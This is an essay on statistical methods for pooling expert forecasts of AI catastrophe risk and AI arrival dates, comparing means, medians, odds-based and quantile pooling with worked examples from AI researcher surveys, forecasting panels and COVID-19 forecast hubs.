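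The survey's best-known forecast, a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, is an arithmetic mean. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and averaged the curves' probabilities for each year. The 5% for extinction is a median, and readers who saw both figures in the same article probably didn't know that they were pooled differently. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both fitting the curves and aggregating them involve judgment calls.

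According to the survey's journal version, 47% of respondents answered the extinction question with a probability of at least 10%. If about 40 more people, 3% of the total, had answered 10% instead of 5%, the survey's median would have doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean would have risen by less than 0.2 percentage points.

The share of respondents giving at least 10% was 51% when the question specified a loss of control over AI, and 41% when it set a limit of a hundred years. It was 38% on a separate question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, which asked respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. Perhaps very worried respondents gave lower figures when they also had to assign probabilities to the good outcomes.

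Answers to that question also became more optimistic between 2022 and 2023 without changing the median. Grace and colleagues report that the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median was 5% in both years, as it had been in 2016. The 2023 survey covered more publication venues, but researchers from the new venues had similar opinions to the others, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the change.

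AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and its FAQ lists the results as "coming soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

People who work on these risks give much higher probabilities. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more. People who consider the risk negligible seldom work on it, so neither figure represents AI experts in general. The question also didn't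 restrict the cause to AI.

| Group and question | Median | Mean | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023: extinction or disempowerment from AI | 5% | 16.2% | 3.2 |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 2.9 |
| The same, through loss of control | 10% | 19.4% | 1.9 |
| AI researchers, 2023: "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 5% | 9% | 1.8 |
| Safety leaders, 2026: extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | 25% | 34.1% | 1.4 |
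| Harvard audience: extinction or disempowerment from AI | 40–60% | 50.5% | about 1 |

The last row comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, in which audience members answered in ranges. The ratio tends to shrink as the median rises because probabilities can't exceed 100%. When the median is 5%, an answer can be up to 95 points above it but only 5 points below, whereas with a median of 50%, an answer can be up to 50 points away in either direction. So the choice between the median and the mean matters most for events that the typical expert considers unlikely.

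### What a panel's median leaves open

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) reports its headline results as medians. In the ninth wave, the median expert put the chance of an AI-caused disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the wave does not report mean forecasts for these questions.

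A median of 2% is consistent with a mean anywhere from about 1% to about 50%. The mean would be about 1% if almost half of the experts said 0% and the rest said 2%, and about 50% if just over half said 2% and the rest were certain of catastrophe. The panel's actual answers are surely less extreme than either case. If the panel's mean were three times its median, as it was for AI researchers in 2023, it would be 6%, but the two groups answered different questions and their answers may be spread differently. Murphy and colleagues found that experts disagree a great deal across the panel's questions, which is a reason to expect a sizeable gap between the mean and the median here too.

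Comparisons between studies can also mislead when one reports a mean and the other a median. The MIT FutureTech study of 24 AI risks averaged its experts' points. Even with pragmatic precautions, five of the risks had an average above a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, according to the University of Queensland (2026). LEAP's median was 0.3% by 2030. Much of the difference comes from the MIT study's far lower threshold for catastrophe, but some of it may come from comparing a mean with a median.

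The difference between two medians also need not equal the median of the experts' individual differences. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP's median expert gave a 4.2% chance of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause by 2050. Subtracting the 2% for AI leaves 2.2%, but this may not be the median of the experts' probabilities for all other causes.

A risk register that lists the median probability of each cause could greatly understate the total risk of a catastrophe when experts agree on that total but disagree about the likely cause. Suppose three experts each see a 9% chance of a global catastrophe, made up of three causes that can't occur together. One expert gives 8.8% to AI and 0.1% each to nuclear war and an engineered pandemic. The second gives 8.8% to nuclear war and the third gives 8.8% to a pandemic, with 0.1% for each of the other causes. The median for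 each cause is 0.1%, and the medians add up to only 0.3%. Adding the geometric means of odds gives about 1.4%. The arithmetic mean for each cause is 3%, and these means add up to the 9% that all three experts believe.

Researchers can avoid this by doing the arithmetic for each person before pooling. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated AI's share of the total risk under different rates of progress by working out each respondent's ratio and then taking the median.

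### Four models and a tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), launched in September 2026, publishes the unweighted median of probabilities from a panel of only four AI models. These are the highest-scoring models on a general index of capabilities, limited to one per model family, and they give probabilities over horizons from six months to 2100. For an AI-caused catastrophe on the scale used in LEAP, the institute reported medians of 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

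The lowest answer for 2050 was 1.5%, from Opus 5, and the highest was 7.5%, from GPT-6 Astra. The median was 6%, so the middle two answers add up to 12% and the mean of all four is 5.25%. The geometric mean of odds is about 4.5%. The mean is lower than the median here because the outlier is the low answer, so using the mean does not always give a higher estimate.

Four answers are too few for the median to be very robust. Without Opus 5 the median would be between 6% and 7.5%, and without GPT-6 Astra between 4.5% and 6%. The models are also far from independent, since two are from OpenAI, two are from Anthropic, and all four have presumably learned from much of the same text, including published expert surveys. No pooling rule can remove a mistake that all four share.

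The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by Karger and colleagues in 2022, had more forecasters, and they disagreed much more. Grace and colleagues list its median probabilities of AI causing human extinction by 2100 as 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts, 2% for experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75% for experts on existential risk in general. The medians for a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity were higher, at 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for experts in the relevant fields.

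Each extinction median had a 95% confidence interval calculated by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the answers and recalculating the median. For AI experts, the interval ran from 0.49% to 10%. One extreme answer has little effect on the median, but a somewhat different group of AI experts could easily have produced a median several times higher or lower.

The case for the median was much stronger on the tournament's question about extinction by 2030. One superforecaster initially gave AI-caused extinction by that date a probability of 21.9%. In a group of 88, that answer alone adds 0.25 percentage points to the mean, which is 2,500 times the group's final median of 0.0001%. If a headline had reported the mean, readers would have taken a number that came almost entirely from one person for the view of dozens.

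### If one expert is right

There is a good justification for the arithmetic mean in the rules of probability. Suppose each of the ten forecasters in the example relies on a different theory of how AI will develop, exactly one theory is correct, and a reader has no idea which. The reader should give each theory a one-in-ten chance of being correct, multiply that chance by the probability of catastrophe under the theory, and add up the results. The total is the mean, 10.2%.

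The two forecasters who said 30% and 50% account for nearly 80% of that figure. A sceptical reader might give these two half the weight of the others, which lowers the result to 6.9%. Leaving them out gives 2.7%, the mean of the remaining eight, which is still higher than the median of all ten. By this argument, a reader who adopts the median as their own probability is more dismissive of the two worried forecasters than someone who leaves them out.

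The weak point is the equal weights, which turn a list of the people who agreed to answer into a probability distribution over theories of AI. Nobody chooses survey samples for that purpose. If five of the ten forecasters learned the same theory from the same teacher, that theory gets half of the weight. The summit attendees' mean and median are far from those of the tournament's superforecasters, so a mean over both groups would depend mostly on how many of each the organizers invited. All of the theories could also be wrong.

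The median also depends on who is on the panel. It counts each expert equally, so inviting more worried experts would raise it. The argument for the mean shows only that someone who gives a minority a real chance of being right has to let the size of the minority's probability affect their own. I think this conclusion is hard to avoid.

### Careless answers and answers of zero

The argument for the mean relies on every answer reflecting a theory worth considering, and some answers don't. Suppose the true risk is 1%, that 95% of respondents say so, and that the other 5% type a random number between 0 and 100. The random answers average 50%, so the mean is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 3.5%. The median stays at 1%, and the geometric mean of odds rises only to about 1.3%.

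Random errors can't cancel out when the true value is close to zero, because almost every mistake is an overestimate. A larger sample doesn't help, because the share of careless respondents stays the same. Respondents who write 50% to mean "no idea" also raise the mean. Dropping the 50% answer in the example, if that is what the forecaster meant, would cut the mean from 10.2% to 5.7%.

Random answers may well have raised AI Impacts' mean of 16.2% somewhat, but most of the gap between that mean and 5% has to come from people who chose a high number on purpose. If careless respondents answered at random and everyone else gave exactly 5%, about a quarter of respondents would have to be careless to produce that mean. The standard deviation would then be 24 points, close to the survey's 23, but only about 22% of respondents would give 10% or more, compared with 47% in the survey.

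The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to careless answers at the low end. A single answer of 0% makes the pooled probability zero, whatever the other forecasters answer, because the method multiplies the odds together. Seven forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave exactly 0% for extinction from AI by 2100. An analyst can replace the zeros with a small number, but the result depends on the number chosen. If one of the 0.1% answers in the ten-forecaster example were 0%, replacing it with one in a million would give a pooled probability of 1.2%. One in a billion would give 0.6%, and one in a quadrillion 0.15%.

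Katja Grace notes in AI Impacts' FAQ that if many of the survey's answers of 0% and 1% stand for tiny fractions of a percent, the median doesn't change and the mean hardly does. The geometric mean of odds would change enormously, however, and readers can't tell from the survey whether a respondent firmly believed the odds were one in a billion or rounded down.

### When everyone learns the same thing

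One advantage of the geometric mean of odds over the arithmetic mean of probabilities is that it gives the same result whether new evidence is taken into account before or after pooling. Suppose all ten forecasters learn of an incident that is four times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. By Bayes' rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, each should multiply their odds by four. The geometric mean of the odds then also rises by a factor of four, which takes the pooled probability from 2.4% to 9.0%. An analyst who updates the pooled figure directly also gets 9.0%.

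With the arithmetic mean, a panel's conclusion depends on whether new evidence arrives before or after the averaging, which seems odd. If the forecasters update first, the mean of their new probabilities is 21.7%. If the analyst averages first and then updates the resulting 10.2%, the answer is 31.2%.

The inconsistency comes from keeping the forecasters' weights equal after the incident. A forecaster who had put the catastrophe at 50% considered the incident much more likely than one who had put it at 0.1%, so the incident is evidence that the first forecaster has the better theory. Bayes' rule raises the weight of the 50% answer from 10% to 19% and lowers the weight of each 0.1% answer to just under 8%. With these new weights, the mean of the updated answers is 31.2%, the same as pooling first gives.

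This is a good answer for an analyst who tracks weights, but published surveys almost never do; each time, they collect new answers and average them with equal weights. The median largely avoids this problem, because multiplying everyone's odds by the same number leaves the forecasters in the same order. In the example, the median moves to 9.3% either way.

### Why success in tournaments may not carry over

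The geometric mean of odds has also generally done better than the average of probabilities in large forecasting tournaments on politics and economics, especially when researchers then push the result further away from 50%. These tournaments let researchers compare pooling rules over hundreds of questions that resolve within months.

The push makes sense when forecasters hold separate pieces of evidence. If ten people each have a different reason to think that a government will survive the year, their combined evidence is stronger than any one reason, so the pooled forecast should be more confident than the typical individual forecast. For a catastrophe, a more confident forecast usually means a lower probability. Multiplying the logarithm of the pooled odds by 1.5, for instance, would turn the 2.4% in the example into 0.4%.

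Forecasters of AI catastrophe mostly know the same facts but disagree about what follows from them. Participants in the 2022 tournament spent months exchanging arguments, with incentives to persuade one another, yet the forecasts of superforecasters and experts remained far apart. If they disagree mainly about which theory is right, pushing the pooled figure towards zero counts one shared reason for optimism many times. The argument for the arithmetic mean applies better in that case.

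The tournament record also comes mostly from questions on which the rules nearly agree. If four forecasters give an election outcome 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, the arithmetic mean is 35% and the geometric mean of odds is 34%. A rule can win many such comparisons by small margins, but this gives little evidence about which rule is better when the choice is between 2.4% and 10.2%. The superforecasters' answers on extinction from AI by 2100 also differed by more than a factor of a billion, which is rare among sincere answers to a tournament question.

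Another exercise by the Forecasting Research Institute shows how much can depend on the rule for combining forecasts when a panel contains two opposed groups. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned participants gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. If each side had eleven members who all gave their side's figure, the arithmetic mean and the median would both be 10.1%, and the geometric mean of odds would be 1.7%. One more sceptic would lower the median to 0.12%, and one more concerned participant would raise it to 20%, while the arithmetic mean would move by less than half a percentage point in either case.

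## Combining whole distributions when experts split into camps

Forecasts from opposed groups of experts are even harder to combine when each expert gives a whole distribution, such as a spread of dates for the arrival of a technology, instead of one probability. The pooled distribution can have a reasonable median and range and still leave out most of what a large minority believes.

Suppose a panel forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Seventy percent of the experts expect slow progress. Each of their forecasts is a bell curve centred on 2060 with a standard deviation of 15 years, which puts the chance of arrival before 2035 at about 5%. The other 30% expect fast progress. Their bell curves are centred on 2030 with a standard deviation of 3 years, which puts that chance at about 95%. Bell curves are crude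 for dates (the fast camp's puts about a sixth of its probability before 2027), but they keep the arithmetic simple.

Depending on the pooling rule, the panel's chance of arrival before 2035 comes out at 32%, 8% or 5%.

### Four rules for one panel

All the rules can start from each expert's cumulative curve, which plots the probability of arrival by each year, with years on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis.

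The linear pool averages these curves vertically. For each year, the analyst averages all the experts' probabilities of arrival by then. For 2035, the result is 0.7 × 4.8% + 0.3 × 95.2%, or about 32%.

In quantile averaging, the analyst picks a percentile, finds the year at which each expert's curve reaches it, and averages those years. The 10th percentile is 2041 for the slow camp and 2026 for the fast camp, and their weighted average gives a pooled 10th percentile of 2036. Repeating this for every percentile gives another bell curve, because both camps' curves are bell curves. Its centre, 2051, and its standard deviation, 11.4 years, are also weighted averages of the camps' figures. On this curve, the chance of arrival before 2035 is 8%.

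To compute the pointwise median, the analyst takes the middle of the experts' probabilities for each year. The middle expert here is always in the slow camp, so the pooled curve is the slow camp's curve and the answer is 5%. Adamczewski notes that taking the middle year at each percentile gives the same curve, so the median is the same whether the analyst pools vertically or horizontally.

The fourth rule summarizes each expert's curve by its parameters and takes the median of each parameter separately. In the example, the median centre is 2060 and the median standard deviation is 15 years, which is the slow camp's curve again. With other panels, this rule can produce a curve that matches no expert's. Suppose three experts have gamma curves, whose mean waiting time is the shape multiplied by the scale. Their shapes are 1, 2 and 10 and their scales are 10, 30 and 5, so their mean waits are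 10, 60 and 50 years. The median shape is 2 and the median scale is 10, so the pooled curve has a mean wait of 20 years, although two of the three experts expect at least 50.

| Pooling rule | Chance before 2035 | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 32% | 2028 | 2052 | 2076 |
| Quantile averaging | 8% | 2036 | 2051 | 2066 |
| Pointwise median, or median of parameters | 5% | 2041 | 2060 | 2079 |

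The linear pool and quantile averaging give almost the same 50% date, but one gives early arrival four times the probability that the other does. A report that gave only the 50% date would omit this difference.

### Where the disagreement goes

A computer would sample a date from the linear pool by picking one expert at random and then drawing a date from that expert's distribution. Three times in ten it would pick a member of the fast camp, and the date would probably be close to 2030. It would sample from the quantile average by picking a percentile at random and averaging all the experts' dates at that percentile, so every draw would combine a fast date with a slow one. The result would fall before 2035 only when the percentile is below about the 8th, where the slow camp's date is 2039 or earlier.

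The linear pool and the quantile average have the same mean, provided the experts' distributions have means. This is because a distribution's mean is the average of its values over all percentiles, and averaging over experts first or percentiles first gives the same result. But Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler showed in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013) that the quantile average is never wider than the linear pool.

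The reason is clearest from the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (2026) gives the linear pool's variance as

σ² = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

where wᵢ is the weight of expert i, μᵢ and σᵢ² are the mean and variance of that expert's distribution, and μ is the pooled mean. The first sum is the average variance within experts' own forecasts. The second is the variance between their means, and it grows as they disagree more.

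In the example, the variance within experts is 0.7 × 15² + 0.3 × 3², or 160. The camps' means are 9 years and 21 years from the pooled mean of 2051, so the variance between experts is 0.7 × 9² + 0.3 × 21², or 189. The total is 349, for a standard deviation of 18.7 years. The quantile average has a variance of 11.4², or 130, which is less than the variance within experts alone. It therefore leaves out all of the disagreement between experts and a little of their average individual uncertainty.

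Changing the size of the fast camp shows how each rule treats a minority as it grows.

| Share of experts in the fast camp | Linear pool, chance before 2035 | Quantile averaging | Pointwise median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| 30% | 32% | 8% | 5% |
| 49% | 49% | 13% | 5% |
| 51% | 51% | 14% | 95% |
| 70% | 68% | 27% | 95% |

The median reflects only the larger camp. Quantile averaging uses both camps' forecasts, but the slow camp's dates are so far away that they make the average date later at every percentile. Even when 70% of the experts are nearly sure that AI will arrive before 2035, the pooled chance is only 27%.

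These differences are largest in the early tail, which matters most to anyone whose preparations take years. Suppose a safety programme that starts at the end of 2026 needs eight years. If AI arrives in 2060 or 2080, the programme will be ready long before it is needed, and the money will have been spent too soon. If AI arrives in 2031, the programme will be half finished. If being unprepared would cause a loss ten times the programme's cost, and the programme would prevent that loss, it is worth starting when the chance of arrival before 2035 is above 10%. The linear pool gives a chance well above 10%, while the other rules give a chance below it.

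### What AI surveys publish

Grace and colleagues used a linear pool to estimate a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 10% date had been 2029 in the previous survey. The 2027 date was only four years away at the time of the survey, and a median would probably have given a later one.

Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data supports that. For every milestone it charts, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it, so the median makes both very early and very late arrival look less likely than the mean does. The raw answers from respondents who were asked for probabilities at fixed years show the same pattern without any curve fitting.

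| Milestone | Mean probability | Median probability | 85th percentile of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence within 10 years | 18.3% | 10% | 50% |
| The same, within 20 years | 34.7% | 30% | 75% |
| Full automation of labor within 10 years | 6.0% | 0% | 10% |
| The same, within 20 years | 12.3% | 2% | 30% |
| The same, within 50 years | 24.7% | 10% | 60% |

The median probability that respondents gave to full automation of labor within ten years was 0%, while the mean was about 6%. On that question, the researchers divide roughly into the two camps of the example. According to Adamczewski, the fitted probabilities for 2080 and 2100 form large clusters near 0% and 100%. Opinions about high-level machine intelligence are less polarized.

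Quantile averaging would not work on this survey. Respondents asked how many years it would take for full automation of labor to reach a 10% chance gave a median of 40 years and a mean of about 508,000, because a few people wrote enormous numbers. An average of years has no upper limit, so a single answer of "never" can push the pooled date past any horizon. In the reanalysis, Adamczewski prefers the median with "very low" confidence, mainly because it gives the same result in both directions.

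Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, used the median of parameters on a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers. They had planned to average probabilities, as AI Impacts does, but switched because earlier research had found the median of parameters more accurate and because it is simpler and less sensitive to outliers. They also averaged probabilities as a check. Both methods gave a 50% date of about 2060, but the median of parameters gave a steeper curve, with less probability on very early and very late dates. Zhang and colleagues think the gamma curve is partly responsible, since it gives "never" zero probability.

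They also reanalysed the answers from AI Impacts' 2016 survey and got a 50% date of 2058. AI Impacts, which averaged the curves, reports 2061. A reader who compared only those two dates would conclude that the choice of method hardly matters.

LEAP's headline dates are medians too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives LEAP's latest timeline for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which it defines roughly as an affordable system that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median dates are 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%. Each date is a separate median of the experts' answers. If every expert whose 25% date is already before 2039 moved it five years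 earlier, the published date would not change.

LEAP's working paper also includes a linear pool for questions on which experts gave several percentiles. Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to each expert's answers and mixed the curves. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the middle half of the mixture runs from 7.3% to 34.6%. The medians of the experts' 25th and 75th percentiles are 9% and 28%. The mixture's range is over 40% wider, although both ranges come from the same answers. Murphy and colleagues warn that the narrower range can't be read as an ordinary confidence interval.

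The working paper used the formula above to attribute 49% of the variation in forecasts to experts' own uncertainty and 51% to their disagreement. Those figures cover all the questions together, but the split varies by question and horizon. Experts' own uncertainty made up 65% of the variation in forecasts of AI-assisted work hours in 2025 and 53% for 2030. For AI-discovered drugs' share of sales in 2027, it made up 41%.

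The two-camp panel has a similar split, with 46% of its variance within experts and 54% between them, but the split alone can't show whether a panel has camps. If the experts' means instead formed a single bell curve around 2051, with the same total variance and split, the linear pool would give about a 20% chance of arrival before 2035, rather than 32%. Readers need the individual forecasts or a chart of the whole mixture to tell the two kinds of panel apart. The mixture is also least reliable in the tails, which matter most for catastrophes, because LEAP collects no percentiles below the 25th or above the 75th and the fitted curves supply the rest.

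### Bands that measure different things

A shaded band around a forecast can show how uncertain the experts are, how much they disagree, or how precisely the survey measured their average. Only the last of these, sampling error, shrinks as more people answer.

The band around AI Impacts' pooled timeline is a 95% bootstrap interval for the average curve, so it shows only sampling error. It narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because about four times as many people took part, and quadrupling a sample roughly halves its sampling error even if nobody's opinion changes.

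A band showing the sampling error of the mean is much narrower than one covering most of the experts' answers. About 850 researchers gave a probability of high-level machine intelligence within fixed numbers of years. For 20 years ahead, their mean was 34.7%, and the middle 70% of their answers ran from 4% to 75%, a range of 71 points. If the standard deviation of the answers was about 35 percentage points, the standard error of the mean is 35 / √850, or 1.2 points, so a 95% band would run from about 32% to 37%, a range of about 5 points.

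Adamczewski accepts that the survey team interprets its band correctly but suspects that some casual readers don't. The reanalysis instead shows the range of the middle half of the respondents' curves, because a band covering 95% of them would fill almost the whole chart. With the questions on tasks and occupations combined, the middle half of the researchers surveyed put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%.

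The bars in AI Impacts' chart of milestones differ again, because they combine the respondents' uncertainty with their disagreement. LEAP's charts of its experts' median forecasts show only disagreement. A policymaker comparing these three charts could easily mistake the narrowest band for the most confident forecast, when it may be narrow only because its survey was the largest.

### When a narrower pool is right

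The linear pool can be too wide even when every expert's distribution is well calibrated, meaning that outcomes fall below the 10th percentile 10% of the time, and likewise for the other percentiles. In that case, the pool is calibrated only if all the distributions are identical. If they differ, it adds the differences between experts to uncertainty that was already the right size. Murphy and colleagues cite this mathematical result in a footnote and say that their mixture is not necessarily the most accurate way to combine forecasts.

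*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* tested the two rules on US professional forecasters' distributions for economic growth and inflation. Quantile averaging did better when the linear pool was too wide, as expected, and also when it was too narrow. This is good evidence for narrower pools in routine forecasting. It may not carry over to AI, because professional forecasters study the same statistics every quarter, learn from their errors, and seldom divide into camps with almost no overlap.

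Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, argue that the choice between the linear pool and quantile averaging should depend on why the forecasts differ. The linear pool suits forecasts that represent rival hypotheses, while quantile averaging suits noisy estimates of the same distribution, because high and low errors cancel out.

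They illustrated this with a simulated epidemic in a population of 1,000, using four models that assumed different rates of transmission. In one version, two models assumed that immunity lasts and two that it wears off after about half a year, so their forecasts differed on whether the disease would fade out after 500 to 1,000 infections or persist and cause 1,500 to 2,000 in a year. The linear pool kept both possibilities. Quantile averaging moved the second peak to between 1,000 and 1,500, outside both predicted ranges. When they generated outcomes under a range of assumptions, the linear pool scored better on 84% of them.

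Assumptions about immunity hardly affected the models' forecasts for the worst week of the epidemic, because the peak came before immunity could wear off. The forecasts differed mainly in their transmission rates, and quantile averaging scored better than the linear pool on 54% of the outcomes. That share rose to 71% when the true rate was the average of the models' rates, so the differences between them really were noise. Howerton and colleagues warn that using a linear pool in the wrong setting exaggerates extreme outcomes and can lead to needlessly drastic action, while using quantile averaging in the wrong setting can leave decision-makers unprepared.

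Disagreement about AI seems to include both kinds of difference. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree about those effects mainly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how soon it will exist. That looks like a dispute between hypotheses, which a pool should preserve. But some of the spread in AI Impacts' dates comes from its two question formats, which produced dates 17 years apart. The linear pool treats that gap as uncertainty about AI, although it is an effect of the questionnaire.

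Overconfidence is another reason to prefer the wider pool. If experts draw their intervals too narrow, as people usually do, the extra width from their disagreement can partly compensate.

### Epidemics as a test

Nobody can yet score pooled forecasts of transformative AI, but epidemiologists have scored their own pooled forecasts over hundreds of weeks. Some of the first of these came from human experts. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) describes 13 surveys of infectious-disease modellers between February and May 2020, when data were sparse and few computer models had published forecasts. McAndrew and Reich combined the answers in a linear pool with equal weights.

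The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined computer forecasts of cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention based its official forecasts on the result. Teams submitted percentiles, which the hub at first averaged (quantile averaging). In July 2020 it switched to taking their median. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, explain that some teams occasionally submitted wildly wrong forecasts because of software errors, bad assumptions or faulty data. In February 2021, for example, Ohio reported a large backlog of deaths at once, and forecasts for the state then differed by several orders of magnitude. In most weeks the mean and the median scored about equally well, but the mean occasionally failed badly. The median was also generally better in Europe.

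This is strong evidence that a median protects a forecast against broken contributions. But the median also shifted the hub's distributions downwards. The combined forecasts of cases already tended to be too low, so this made their calibration worse.

Minority forecasts in the hub were also sometimes right. In July 2021 a single model, Karlen-pypm, predicted rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave and had by far the best score at that time. A few weeks later, as the wave began to subside, it still predicted growth and had the worst score. In January 2022 another model, JHUAPL-Bucky, was one of the few that predicted the rise of Omicron, but it then overshot near the peak. When the hub experimented with weighting models by past performance, the results were poor in both waves because the weights gave these models more influence just as their forecasts went wrong.

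Ray and colleagues considered removing outlying forecasts before pooling, but recognized that when cases grow exponentially, the one or two models that are right can look just like the broken ones. They also point out that a linear pool would have widened whenever the models disagreed, but would have been more exposed to bad forecasts. They compared the median with quantile averaging and did not test a linear pool, so their results can't show how it would have done.

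A sister project, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, did test it. The hub asked four to nine teams at a time for projections months ahead under stated assumptions about vaccines, restrictions and new variants. The organizers thought the models represented different hypotheses, so from the fourth round they used a trimmed linear pool, which drops the highest and lowest probabilities at each point and averages the rest. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) scored the projections for weeks in which the assumptions had stayed reasonably close to reality. The trimmed pool beat both the full linear pool and the median of the percentiles.

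The individual models were far too confident. Their 95% intervals for weekly cases typically contained the outcome only 40% of the time, while the trimmed pool's contained it 79% of the time. The results for hospitalizations and deaths were similar. Even a pool that kept most of the disagreement was too narrow, although in theory pooling calibrated experts makes the intervals too wide.

The hub's pooled median was especially poor at warning of rises in hospitalizations, cases or deaths. When these were rising, the median showed a rise only 24% of the time, while the 95th percentile did so 46% of the time. The 95th percentile gave somewhat more false alarms, as 38% of the rises it predicted were real, compared with 45% for the median.

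Trimming is a compromise between the linear pool and the median, since removing more and more answers from both ends eventually leaves only the middle. Suppose the two-camp panel has seven slow members and three fast ones. The full linear pool gives a 32% chance of arrival before 2035. Dropping the highest and lowest probabilities lowers this to 27%, and dropping two from each end lowers it to 20%. Dropping three from each end removes the whole fast camp and leaves 5%. A camp of three therefore keeps some influence under light trimming, but even the lightest trim removes a lone dissenting forecast, such as that of the one model that predicted the Delta wave.

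## Averaging over scenarios and multiplying steps

Even one expert's probability is usually an average. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 2% may see little danger if AI progress is slow and much more if it is fast. The law of total probability gives the rule for combining such views. If exactly one of the scenarios S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ will happen, the probability of a catastrophe C is

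P(C) = P(S₁) × P(C | S₁) + P(S₂) × P(C | S₂) + … + P(Sₙ) × P(C | Sₙ)

where P(C | S₁) is a conditional forecast, the chance of a catastrophe if scenario S₁ happens. Each conditional forecast counts in proportion to the probability of its scenario. An unlikely but dangerous scenario can therefore supply most of the risk while the total stays small.

### Slow worlds and rapid worlds

The ninth wave of LEAP asked experts for some of these conditional forecasts. In its slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In its rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these median chances of a catastrophe caused by AI:

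| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | Overall | If progress is rapid | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 5 |

The institute describes the difference between the two worlds as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100 but too low for 2030.

Suppose one expert's answers for 2050 matched the medians, and the expert considered only the slow and rapid worlds. They would have to give the rapid world a 25% chance, since 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%. The rapid world would then account for more than 60% of the risk. The expert would expect the risk to be either 1% or 5%, rather than the 2% average, and should know which by 2030.

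A government can't tell from the fivefold ratio how much risk it could remove by slowing AI down. A forecaster who learns that progress was rapid also learns, for instance, that no government stopped it, and some of the extra risk may come from facts like that. The institute says only that its scenarios allow it to "partially identify" the risk added by rapid progress.

In the same wave, the median expert expects about two of the world's ten largest economies to be authoritarian in 2040, the same number as today (China and Russia) on the index LEAP uses. If AI progress is rapid, however, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will have joined them, and a 5% chance that at least three will.

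Readers can also make the opposite mistake of treating a conditional forecast as an overall one. The experts estimated a 50% chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2035, assuming that one happens at all. They put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 62%, so the overall chance by 2035 is closer to 31%.

The AIRO dashboard conditions its forecasts on a capability score that people can check within months. Its four AI models predict the highest score that any AI system will have six months later on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability. They then forecast catastrophes again, assuming a higher or lower score than expected. In September 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the risk by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when each model assumed its own 75th-percentile score. That factor would raise the dashboard's overall figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%. If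 risk always rises with capability, the top quarter of capability outcomes must contain at least about 36% of the risk (25% × 1.42).

There is some evidence that the models' forecasts partly echo the expert surveys they learned from. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found that 18% of AI systems' explanations for their estimates referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. It also found that models that reasoned for longer acknowledged more tail risk without changing their best guess, so a survey that recorded only best guesses would miss the difference.

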